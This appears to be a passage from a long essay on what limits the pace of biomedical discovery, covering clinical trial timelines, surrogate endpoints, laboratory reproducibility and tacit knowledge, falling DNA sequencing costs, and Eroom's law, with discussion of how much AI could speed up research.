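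This is encouraging, since the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL. But the groups were small. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 mL between the groups, with a margin of error of about 125 mL, so chance could explain it.

The trial lasted about 14 months, from June 2023 to August 2024, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Recruitment alone took nine months. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped the usual Phase 2b trial in China. Even so, two more years passed before the first Phase 3 patient took the drug.

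Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that first dose on 9 September 2026. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, which would mean late 2029 or 2030. No regulator has yet approved the drug.

If that forecast is right, approval will come more than six years after the start of Phase 2a. The two treatment periods add up to only 15 months, about a fifth of that time. Most of the rest is organisational, though the disease is also uncommon, which limits recruitment. If each centre recruits at the same rate as in Phase 2a, enrolling 320 patients will take about 19 months. Doubling the number of centres could halve that, but the last patient enrolled would still need a year of treatment.

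AI seems to have cut the time it takes to reach a candidate drug by 1 to 2.5 years. That is useful, but better-organised trials could save more time.

### Shortcuts and how they fail

The usual way to shorten a medical trial is to measure a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. A trial to show longer survival would probably need more patients or more time, since people with the disease typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

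A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people who had them were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a later large trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

The same problem could affect research on ageing, where the true outcome takes decades to observe. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered people's "biological age" according to six ageing clocks, which are statistical models that estimate age from molecules in the body. Agreement between six clocks makes a fluke in any one less worrying, but it does not show that the people will live longer, since all six might respond to a change that has no effect on lifespan.

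Engineers often speed up ageing with heat. For a single chemical reaction, the speed-up is roughly

Acceleration = exp[(E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, R is the gas constant, and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the reaction responds to heat. If E is 50 kilojoules per mole, raising a product from 25°C to 55°C makes it age about six times faster, so a 19-month test can stand in for ten years. If E is really 70, the speed-up is thirteenfold, and the same test represents about 21 years. An engineer who has the wrong value will misjudge the product's life by a factor of two.

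Heat may also speed up the wrong process. Charging a lithium-ion battery in the cold can coat one of its electrodes with metallic lithium, which shortens its life. Warming the battery makes this less likely, so a hot test could miss the main cause of failure in a cold climate.

Another approach is to predict a battery's life from its first few weeks. In 2019 researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute did this with 124 cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Their model predicted total life from the first 100 cycles with an average error of about 9%. However, they had to run many cells to the end of their lives to train it, and the cells all had the same chemistry. A new chemistry may fail in a way that can't be detected in its first 100 cycles.

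Biologists can sometimes switch to an organism that grows faster. McCarty suggests *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs. Thirty doublings, enough to turn one cell into a billion, would take under five hours instead of ten. This works well when researchers only need the bacterium to copy DNA, but badly when the organism itself is the subject, because they cannot learn how human retinal cells clear debris by studying a fast-growing bacterium.

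Vaccine researchers have a more drastic option, the human challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to fall ill. This can give a result in weeks with fewer than a hundred people. But for safety the trial usually enrols healthy young adults, so the results may reveal little about how well a vaccine protects the old and frail, and it is too small to detect rare side effects. Researchers also need time to prepare a suitable dose of the virus and get ethical approval. The first COVID-19 challenge study began in Britain in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

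Researchers need to check most of these shortcuts against the slow outcomes they replace. Checking a new measure of human ageing could take decades, unless researchers already have old blood samples from people whose later health is on record. AI could learn a great deal from such collections without more waiting, but the collections cannot show what a new drug would have done to people who never took it.

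### Could a century of biology fit into ten years?

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speed-up. He starts from the claim that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

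Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on talent than on long experiments. The same few researchers often make several of them, many came from small projects that nobody expected much of, and some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also thinks most of these discoveries are independent, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once.

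His reasoning about delays explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both are a hundredfold speed-up. If every discovery needed three years of unavoidable experiments, but any number could proceed in parallel, there would be no results in the first year and possibly a huge number in the fourth.

For medicines, he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. A standard rule for the number of patients needed in each group is

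Patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread / effect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of patients' results. In rentosertib's Phase 2a trial it was roughly 180 mL. Detecting an average benefit of 40 mL would then take about 320 patients per group, while a benefit of 160 mL would take only 20. Better drugs would therefore make recruitment much faster, though they would not shorten a year of treatment. Amodei expects about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well, with a few attempts needed.

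The evidence for the tenfold figure is weaker. Successful researchers may keep making discoveries partly because success brings them money and good colleagues. A lack of data also partly explains the delay with CRISPR. Biologists recognised in 2005 that bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA, after sequencing had produced enough genomes to compare. Amodei adds that other discoveries waited years because the scientific community would not support them, but more intelligence might not fix that institutional failure.

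Amodei's forecast also depends on the rest of biology speeding up. If tool discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times faster while everything else stays the same, progress is 5.5 times faster. Ten years then bring 55 years' worth, just enough to reach the bottom of his range. But if using the tools is a separate step that takes half the time, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 1.8 times. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that most other advances follow from the tools.

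CRISPR suggests that medicines can be slow to follow the discovery of a tool. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program it to cut chosen DNA, but no regulator approved a CRISPR treatment until November 2023. At that pace, a tool discovered in the fifth year of Amodei's decade would not lead to an approved medicine until after the decade ended.

Blekhman uses Amdahl's law to argue that AI mostly speeds up tasks that were never the main source of delay, such as reading papers and forming hypotheses. This is a fair criticism of current tools, but Amodei is imagining AI that also runs experiments and invents new methods. The institutional delays Blekhman lists are a bigger problem for Amodei, because even a brilliant AI biologist would have to wait for ethics committee approval.

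McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks he overlooks the laboratory tools that biology needs first. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. McCarty thinks AI needs faster experiments and better measurements before it can understand cells well enough to invent the tools Amodei is counting on.

Other critics find the forecast far too cautious. They see no reason for AI to stop improving once it is somewhat better than the best scientists, and they expect a much more capable system to build technology, perhaps including molecular machines, that speeds up experiments. Amodei agrees that AI would keep improving but thinks other limits would increasingly determine the pace. He also says that the progress he describes is close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. That is a reason to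 slow down, but it doesn't show that faster progress is impossible.

The critics' case is strongest for delays that come from organisation or a poor choice of experiment, and weakest where the outcome itself is slow. Ten years is enough for about ten successive one-year trials, three to five successive mouse lifetimes, or one drug's progress from Phase 2a to approval at rentosertib's pace. Amodei's forecast is therefore more plausible for knowledge about cells than for proven treatments for slow diseases. He concedes a version of this, saying that if AI did double the human lifespan within a decade, people might not yet know it.

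## Why are laboratory procedures hard to write down and repeat?

The times in the previous section are for experiments that work. Many fail, even when experienced scientists follow a published method, and every failure means another wait. One reason is tacit knowledge, which is skill that practitioners have not written down and may be unable to put into words. An AI that has read every paper in a field still lacks this knowledge.

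The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi said in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and Polanyi worked out that for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

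The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar gap in physics. In the early 1970s he interviewed scientists in British laboratories who were trying to copy a new type of carbon dioxide laser, first built in Canada. None of them got one working from published descriptions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and advice from someone who only understood the design was not enough. Builders were unaware of some of what they knew. One of the electrical leads had to be short, and some builders got this right by copying the layout of a working laser without realising that the length mattered.

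A researcher who builds a laser can easily tell whether it works. But when a biologist tries to repeat a surprising finding and sees nothing, the finding may be false or the biologist may have made a mistake, and they cannot tell which from the result alone. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress.

### Fifty experiments out of 193

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology measured how often published methods are good enough to follow. From 2013 to 2020, its researchers tried to repeat important experiments from 53 influential papers. They finished few of these experiments, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021).

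| Stage | Experiments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 193 | 100% |
| Protocol submitted for peer review | 97 | 50% |
| Protocol accepted | 87 | 45% |
| Laboratory work started | 76 | 39% |
| Completed | 50 | 26% |

The team could not design any of the 193 experiments from the paper alone. The papers often left out details such as how many cells to inject into each mouse, how crowded the cells should be before adding DNA, and the exact day on which to take a measurement. One reply to a request for details was that "a standard procedure was used." The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or did not reply.

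Even complete protocols reviewed by experts often failed in the laboratory. Of the 76 experiments the team started, 51 needed changes, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of them. One experiment required at least 80% of a batch of cancer cells to switch on an added gene before the main test could begin. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80%, so it could not test the claim.

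These numbers overstate how much of the problem is tacit knowledge. The team dropped some feasible experiments to save money for others, and some authors refused to share materials. A missing catalogue number is an easily fixed omission rather than a skill that is hard to describe. Some of the original findings may also have been wrong or exaggerated. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median size of the positive effects in the completed experiments was 85% smaller than in the original papers.

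The average replication took 197 weeks, of which the experiments took 90. Much of the rest went on designing protocols, getting them reviewed and writing up the results. AI could speed up a lot of that work, but it could not get answers from original authors who are unwilling to help.

### Where the differences come from

Scientists don't always know what is in their reagents. In a blog post on laboratory automation, Carroll recalls buying a fresh coconut as a PhD student because coconut water contains hormones that help plant cells recover after researchers remove their walls. Biologists have not identified all of these hormones, and harsh processing makes the water useless, so a protocol that just listed coconut water would probably fail. Other reagents are well understood but hard to get. The cancer team waited more than a year for a legal agreement that would let another laboratory send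 it a piece of DNA, and eventually made its own copy.

Genetic differences between animals can reverse a result. In 2000 the biologist Gordon Lithgow reported that antioxidants made roundworms live 44% longer, according to Cosmos' *Roundworms test our progress on anti ageing*. A colleague then tried for nearly a year to repeat the result and failed, according to *A long journey to reproducible results*, a commentary by Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips. The three later set up a joint project to find drugs that reliably lengthen worms' lives.

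As part of that project, Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues tested ten compounds on six strains of worm from two species (*Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, 2017). The compound NP1 lengthened median lifespan by about 30% in all three strains of one species, but shortened it by about 30% in one strain of the other. Two laboratories using different strains could therefore publish opposite findings about the same compound and both be right. The dye Thioflavin T was more dependable, lengthening life in five of the six strains.

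Using an instrument can also require judgement. The operator of a flow cytometer, for example, decides how brightly a cell must glow to count as positive. The cancer team lists this threshold among the details missing from published methods.

The way people handle samples can matter just as much. Two laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, spent about a year trying to understand why they got different results when they sorted cells from human breast tissue. William Hines and colleagues explained in 2014 that one laboratory had stirred the tissue vigorously to separate the cells, while the other had rocked it gently for much longer. The laboratories discovered the difference only after working side by side on the same tissue.

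The worm project had similar trouble. Its leaders once spent an hour of a conference call debating how to pick up a worm, because some batches lived a day longer with gentler technicians, and a worm lives for only about three weeks. Even after they agreed on a technique, lifespans differed by three days between laboratories, because one laboratory counted a worm's age from when the egg hatched and the others from when it was laid. The discrepancy had nothing to do with skill, and a sentence in the protocol would have prevented it.

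### When everything is supposed to be the same

Some differences between laboratories remain after researchers have matched everything they can think of. In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek reported giving 379 mice the same six behavioural tests at the same time in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. They matched the strains, food, bedding, lighting, cage-cleaning schedule, equipment and test protocols, as Crabbe explains in *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior* (2004).

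Genes had the largest effect on most behaviours, and the differences between strains in their preference for alcohol were almost the same at all three sites. But the Edmonton mice seemed less anxious than the others, and some strains there reacted differently to cocaine. The researchers never found out why. It was possibly because different people did the testing at each site, and the experimenter in Edmonton wore a respirator because of an allergy to mice.

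A larger dataset makes that explanation more plausible. Over several years, 12 people in another laboratory timed how long 8,034 mice took to pull their tails out of hot water. In a data-mining analysis, the best predictor of a mouse's response was who had done the test, followed closely by the mouse's strain. The laboratory then tested 192 new mice and confirmed that both mattered, along with the time of day.

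The laboratory can even change the direction of a result. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* reports that one mouse strain stretched out cautiously more often than another on an anxiety test in Giessen, but less often in Munich. The strains did not differ in three other cities. For most behaviours, however, the laboratory affected only the size of the difference between strains.

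The worm researchers did better, almost eliminating systematic differences between their three laboratories after more than a year of pilot experiments. Lucanic and colleagues then measured the lifespans of 22 strains and worked out where the remaining variation came from.

| Source of variation in worm lifespan | Share |
|---|---|
| Systematic differences between laboratories | About 0% |
| Species or strains that responded differently in one laboratory | About 8% |
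| Species and strain | 20% |
| Repeat trials in the same laboratory | 9% |
| Plates within a trial | 6% |
| Unexplained, including chance differences between worms | 57% |

Repeating an experiment in the same laboratory a month later could change the result as much as switching to a different species. One strain died early in some trials and lived long in others, with no intermediate results. The researchers could not attribute these differences to the technician, the site, the batch of reagents, or the overall temperature and humidity. This is a harder problem than tacit knowledge, because no expert knew what caused the differences.

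### How small failures add up

Most procedures have many steps, so a small chance of error at each one can make the whole experiment likely to fail. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each step works 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%, and at 99% it is about 90%.

The time lost to a failure depends on when someone notices it. In the earlier ten-round project, each round includes 14 days of laboratory work. Suppose that work consists of ten equal steps, each with a 90% chance of working.

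| When the laboratory notices a failure | What it repeats | Expected laboratory time per round |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | Everything | 40 days |
| Immediately | Everything | 26 days |
| Immediately | Only the failed step | 16 days |

In the worst case, with 3 days of thinking per round, the project takes about 430 days instead of 170. Instant thinking would then speed it up by a factor of only 1.07, compared with 1.2 when every experiment works. Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% would cut the project to about 185 days. Unreliable procedures therefore increase the share of the project's time that goes to experiments, and AI that prevented failures or spotted them early could save far more time than AI that only thought faster.

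A laboratory with enough equipment could also run several copies at once. If failures are independent, running five copies raises the chance that at least one works from 35% to 88%. Extra copies don't help if they all fail because of the same missing detail, as with the cancer cells that never reached 80%.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for eight weeks and set them five tasks, including pipetting accurately, growing human cells and joining pieces of DNA. The participants had safety training but were not taught laboratory technique. Half could use the internet but not language models, and the other half could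 use both the internet and the leading models of the time.

The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it, as did five of the 76 without them, which is not a significant difference. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

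When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have somewhat reduced people's chances of success, or more than doubled them.

Language models showed some signs of helping. People who had them got further through the procedures on average and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The models did less well at choosing DNA fragments and reagents, often giving wrong answers that a beginner could not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like by seeing them.

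The trial is also evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult to learn without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which scientists usually pass on in person. Yet 55% of the participants without language models learned to do it using only online resources and practice.

The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors when analysing DNA sequences and writing protocols. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much current models can help beginners, and even weaker evidence about how much they can help trained scientists, who are better at spotting bad advice.

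Models have done better at improving procedures that skilled people or robots carry out. One example is GPT-5's cheaper recipe for making protein outside cells. In December 2025, OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio also reported that GPT-5 had made a standard DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Scientists tested the changes the model suggested, and it used the results to suggest more. Both reports come from OpenAI, which has an interest in impressive results, and each covers only one procedure.

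This kind of trial and error can work around tacit knowledge, because nobody has to explain why a step works. A model that varied the layout of Collins's laser would eventually have found that the lead had to be short. But this approach requires more experiments, which are quick when a reaction gives its result the same day and slow when each attempt means waiting for a mouse to age.

### What robots would record

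Supporters of laboratory automation argue that robots turn tacit steps into recorded ones. A robot cannot follow an instruction to mix gently, so someone has to specify the speed and duration. The robot can then log what it did, and another laboratory with the same equipment can run the same program. If two laboratories had automated their preparation of breast tissue, they could have compared settings and seen at once that one was stirring and the other rocking.

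This argument is persuasive for steps that robots can perform, because robots would reduce differences in handling. In the mouse-tail test, removing the human experimenter might have removed the largest source of variation. Better records would also give AI more information to use. The program could identify the experimenter as a factor only because the laboratory had kept unusually thorough notes.

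But automation would not remove every difference. *IntelliCage* describes a study in which four European laboratories observed 288 mice in cages that recorded their behaviour automatically. The strains ranked in the same order of activity at every laboratory, but the absolute levels could vary between laboratories. In the worm project, lifespan did not differ measurably between the people doing the work once they all followed the same procedures, so a robot would probably have recorded the same swings from month to month. A machine can only record what someone has thought to measure, and software can misinterpret a good recording, as happened with X-ray patterns in a robotic materials laboratory in 2023.

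Crabbe warns that if every laboratory uses identical conditions, scientists may waste years on an effect that exists only under those conditions, or miss one that appears only under others. A thousand identical robots could all produce the same result, even if it fails anywhere else. Deliberately varying the conditions would reveal the problem but require more experiments.

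## Have cheaper measurements and DNA synthesis made discovery faster?

A laboratory can afford to vary its conditions and repeat its work only if each experiment is cheap. Experiments in genetics have become much cheaper, and the price of reading a human genome has fallen more than 100,000-fold since 2001. Yet a new drug costs far more to develop than it did before anyone could read a genome. This suggests that cheap measurement is not enough to speed up discovery, since the effect should be visible by now, especially in medicine.

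### The price of reading and writing DNA

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, and a human genome has about three billion of them. Sequencing means reading the bases, and synthesis means building a chain with chosen bases. McCarty gives prices for both, and the last row below shows what a whole gene would cost at his price per base.

| Item | Early price | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
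| Reading a human genome | $100 million (2001) | $700 (2021) | 140,000-fold |
| Making one base of DNA | $20 (2000) | $0.10 (2024) | 200-fold |
| Making a gene of 3,000 bases | $60,000 | $300 | 200-fold |

The genome prices come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which published costs for the sequencing centres it funds from 2001 to 2022. By 2022 a genome cost about $500, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* shows that the figures include labour, chemicals, instruments, overheads and the first stage of data processing. They leave out quality control and the work of finding and interpreting a person's genetic variants, which is often what a doctor or biologist wants. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* adds that the data are not adjusted for inflation, so the real fall was somewhat larger.

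The way genomes were sequenced also changed. Until 2007, the NHGRI figures were based on machines that read pieces of 500 to 600 bases and covered the genome six times. The machines that took over in 2008 mostly read much shorter pieces, so they had to cover the genome about 30 times, and they relied on an existing human genome to put the pieces in order. Sequencing a genome therefore required five times as much reading, and the price of reading each base fell by a factor of about 700,000.

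More recent prices come mostly from sellers. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) advertises a "sub-$100 genome", and in February 2025 a competitor, Ultima Genomics, claimed $80. Such prices usually cover only the chemicals and disposable parts, so they are not comparable with the NHGRI series. NHGRI warns that laboratories and companies count costs in different ways.

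Reading DNA became cheap because engineers learned to read hundreds of millions of fragments at once, using the same wash of chemicals for all of them. Reading only has to produce data, so a tiny amount of each fragment is enough, and reading the same stretch 30 times averages out the errors.

Errors are a bigger problem in writing DNA than in reading it. Manufacturers usually add one base at a time, and a few of the growing chains go wrong at every step. If each addition works 99.5% of the time, 37% of the chains are correct after 200 bases, but only about one in three million after 3,000. Companies therefore make short pieces, join them and check the result. They can make many short pieces in parallel, which has helped to bring the price down, but each customer wants a different molecule, in usable amounts and without mistakes. McCarty says prices have been flat or rising since 2020. A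 team that designs 1,000 large proteins on a computer would still have to spend about $300,000 on DNA to test them all.

Single-cell sequencing, which measures the activity of genes in one cell at a time, has benefited from the same machines. In 2009 biologists measured a few cells picked out by hand. Laboratories now process tens of thousands in a run, and the price per cell has dropped from many dollars to well under one, though quoted prices often leave out either the sequencing or the cost of getting the tissue. Lower prices per cell don't increase the number of patients in a study. A hundred thousand cells from one tumour can show how that tumour varies, but they count as only one patient in a study of who will respond to a drug.

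### Eroom's law

In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues named the opposite trend in medicine Eroom's law. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the decline came to roughly a hundredfold over 60 years.

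Eroom's law describes the rising cost of developing each new drug, not a slowdown in finding them. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while spending grew enormously.

Eroom's law, the decline in new drugs approved per dollar of research spending, is better evidence about earlier technologies than about cheap sequencing. Sequencing a genome still cost millions of dollars at the start of 2008, and a drug usually takes more than ten years to get from an idea to approval, so the decline doesn't show that cheap sequencing achieved nothing. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years earlier. Neither improvement stopped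 the decline, though it might have been steeper without them.

The decline in the number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010. Charles River, a company that does research for drug makers, counts 20 approvals in 2005 and 46 in 2025. But the newer drugs tend to treat fewer patients, and spending has also risen. Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, also finds that efficiency has stabilised without a sustained recovery. It puts the cost of a novel drug at more than $3.5 billion.

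Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that, among the very large companies it follows, the average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of about 50% after adjusting for general inflation. The expected return on that spending fell from 10.1% to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Most of the recovery came from GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. Deloitte calculates that without them the 2025 return would have been 2.9%, down from 3.8% the year before.

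### Why a better test can beat more tests

Scannell and Bosley think the main problem is that the tests don't predict what happens in patients well enough. They measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation, ρ, between its results and the outcome that matters, across all the candidates a laboratory might test. If ρ is 1, the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and if it is 0, the laboratory might as well choose at random. A test can be reliable without being valid. If a drug works in a certain type of mouse every time but never in people, using more mice won't make the test better at predicting what happens in patients.

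A simple calculation shows how much validity matters. Suppose the true benefits of the candidates follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average, and so do the test scores. A candidate with a score of y then has an average true benefit of ρy. If the laboratory tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score,

Average true benefit of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among N

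| Candidates tested | Expected highest score | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

With 1,000 candidates and a ρ of 0.5, the benefit is 1.62. Testing 10,000 candidates instead raises it to 1.93, and raising ρ to 0.6 with the original 1,000 raises it slightly more. The highest score rises slowly with N because exceptional candidates are rare, whereas the benefit is proportional to ρ. Doubling the benefit without raising ρ would require testing more than ten billion candidates.

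The advantage of a better test grows with the size of the search. With 100,000 candidates, raising the correlation between test results and true outcomes (ρ) from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the final pick as much as testing about 80 times as many candidates. Testing a hundred candidates with a ρ of 0.6 gives a better pick than testing a million with a ρ of 0.3.

Scannell and Bosley modelled how often a candidate chosen by testing would be good enough for patients if, for example, only one in 100 or one in 100,000 candidates were. Over much of the range they examined, a 0.1 increase in ρ, the correlation between test results and benefit to patients, mattered more than testing ten times as many candidates. Testing more candidates had a large effect mainly when the test was already good and good candidates were very rare. The results were often, but not always, similar when they replaced the model's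 bell curve with other distributions.

They also found that several mediocre tests in a row work less well than one good test. When one candidate in ten was good enough, finding each good one meant screening 14 candidates with a single test with a ρ of 0.9. With three tests with a ρ of 0.6, it meant screening 70, and more of the choices were still wrong. Adding a test can even make decisions worse if it mostly agrees with an earlier test and poorly predicts the outcome in patients. Agreement between laboratory models is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

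The same arithmetic applies to AI. Software that proposes a thousand times as many molecules increases N, and Scannell told Lubroth that training AI on poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second." He is more enthusiastic about companies that start with a realistic test and then use AI to scale it up. This fits the table, where going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds twice as much benefit at a ρ of 0.6 as at 0.3. AI would help most if it raised ρ, by predicting patients' responses more accurately than tests in cells and mice do.

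### What a wrong choice costs

Better tests save time as well as money, because bad choices end in failed clinical trials that can last for years. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, set out to put a value on this. Drug companies usually forecast a project by multiplying together the historical success rates of each stage, as though the stages were independent. In the new model, as Scannell explained to Lubroth, the chance of passing a stage depends on whether the drug is any good:

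Chance of passing = (share of good drugs × chance a good drug passes) + (share of bad drugs × chance a bad drug passes)

Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 2 and 20 of them work. If Phase 2 passes 80% of the good drugs and 30% of the bad ones, 16 good drugs and 24 bad ones reach Phase 3. A more valid measurement that let through only 15% of the bad drugs would cut the 24 bad drugs to 12 and still pass the same 16 good ones. But the Phase 2 pass rate would fall from 40% to 28%, so a manager who judged the programme by how many drugs got through each stage would think it had got worse.

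Companies also have little incentive to develop better tests, according to Scannell. A strong patent can protect a new molecule, but if a better test reveals a good drug target, competitors can pursue the same target as soon as early trial results are public, without having paid for the test.

### Why did drugs become so expensive?

If validity matters so much, a slow decline in it could have cancelled out huge gains in throughput. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best tests fall out of use because they lead to good drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid led to very good drugs, which became cheap when their patents expired, so companies had little reason to keep looking. Research then moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor. A poor model can stay in use for decades because it never leads to a drug good enough to end the search.

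A model can be valid for some cancer patients and not others. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues point out in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that researchers tested older chemotherapy drugs mostly on fast-growing cells. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs worked well against childhood leukaemias but did much less for most slow-growing cancers.

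The weakness of this explanation is that hardly anyone can measure ρ, so ρ can be made to fit almost any decline. Drugs that fail in the laboratory aren't tested in patients, so nobody finds out which of them would have worked. Even with good data, researchers would need hundreds of drugs to distinguish a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter, which explains a lot but is very hard to observe directly.

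The history they cite is also open to other readings. They report that testing a few hundred compounds in live animals in the 1930s produced more antibacterial drugs than testing about ten million against isolated bacterial targets did around 2000. Live-animal tests may have been better at finding drugs, but the chemists of the 1930s were also looking for the first drugs of their kind, while their successors needed something better than penicillin and the drugs that followed it.

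A new drug has to improve on the drugs already available, which Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. A new drug for high blood pressure would have to improve on several cheap ones that already work well. This raises the cost of a commercially useful discovery even if finding an active molecule is no harder than before.

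Regulation also added to the cost. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, a 1962 law required American companies to prove that their drugs worked, and later scandals led to further requirements. Scannell thinks regulators mostly reflected what the public wanted, since few people would accept the way researchers experimented on patients in the 1950s. Companies probably added to the cost too, because drug research was so profitable until about 2000 that they tended to respond to problems by spending more.

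The most popular explanation is that researchers have used up the easy discoveries. Scannell and Bosley object that this is often circular, because people judge how easy a discovery was by how much it cost. Their own theory is a more specific version of it, in which researchers are running out of diseases with good laboratory tests. These causes all reinforce one another, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed to the hundredfold decline.

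The best evidence for the validity explanation comes from fields that a new test transformed. For years companies could not develop drugs that acted directly on the hepatitis C virus, because they could not grow it well in cultured cells. Biologists then created replicons, pieces of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells. Replicons let companies screen and improve drugs against the virus, and the resulting pills now cure most patients. Looser regulation or a lack of older drugs would not explain why companies needed replicons before they could develop these drugs.

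### Where cheap sequencing did speed things up

Cheap sequencing has helped most when the sequence itself nearly answers the question. Geneticists knew roughly where the Huntington's disease gene was in 1983 but took another ten years to find it. By 2009, researchers could find the gene behind Miller syndrome, a rare disorder that affects the face and limbs, by sequencing the protein-coding DNA of four patients. If one faulty gene causes a disease, a test that reads every gene has very high predictive validity, and making it cheaper lets doctors use it on many more families.

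Scientists tracking an epidemic can likewise check whether a virus has mutated by reading its genome. Laboratories in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus from samples taken in November 2021, and the World Health Organization named it a variant of concern on 26 November, less than three weeks after the earliest sample was taken. Finding out how ill Omicron made people took longer, because researchers had to wait for people to catch it and then recover or die.

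Genetics has probably also contributed to the rise in drug approvals. Scannell attributes part of the increase to drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, because researchers can build realistic laboratory models of these diseases and choose the right patients. Financial incentives for rare-disease drugs may also account for some of the increase. He thinks genetics has helped much less with common diseases, where many genes each have a small effect.

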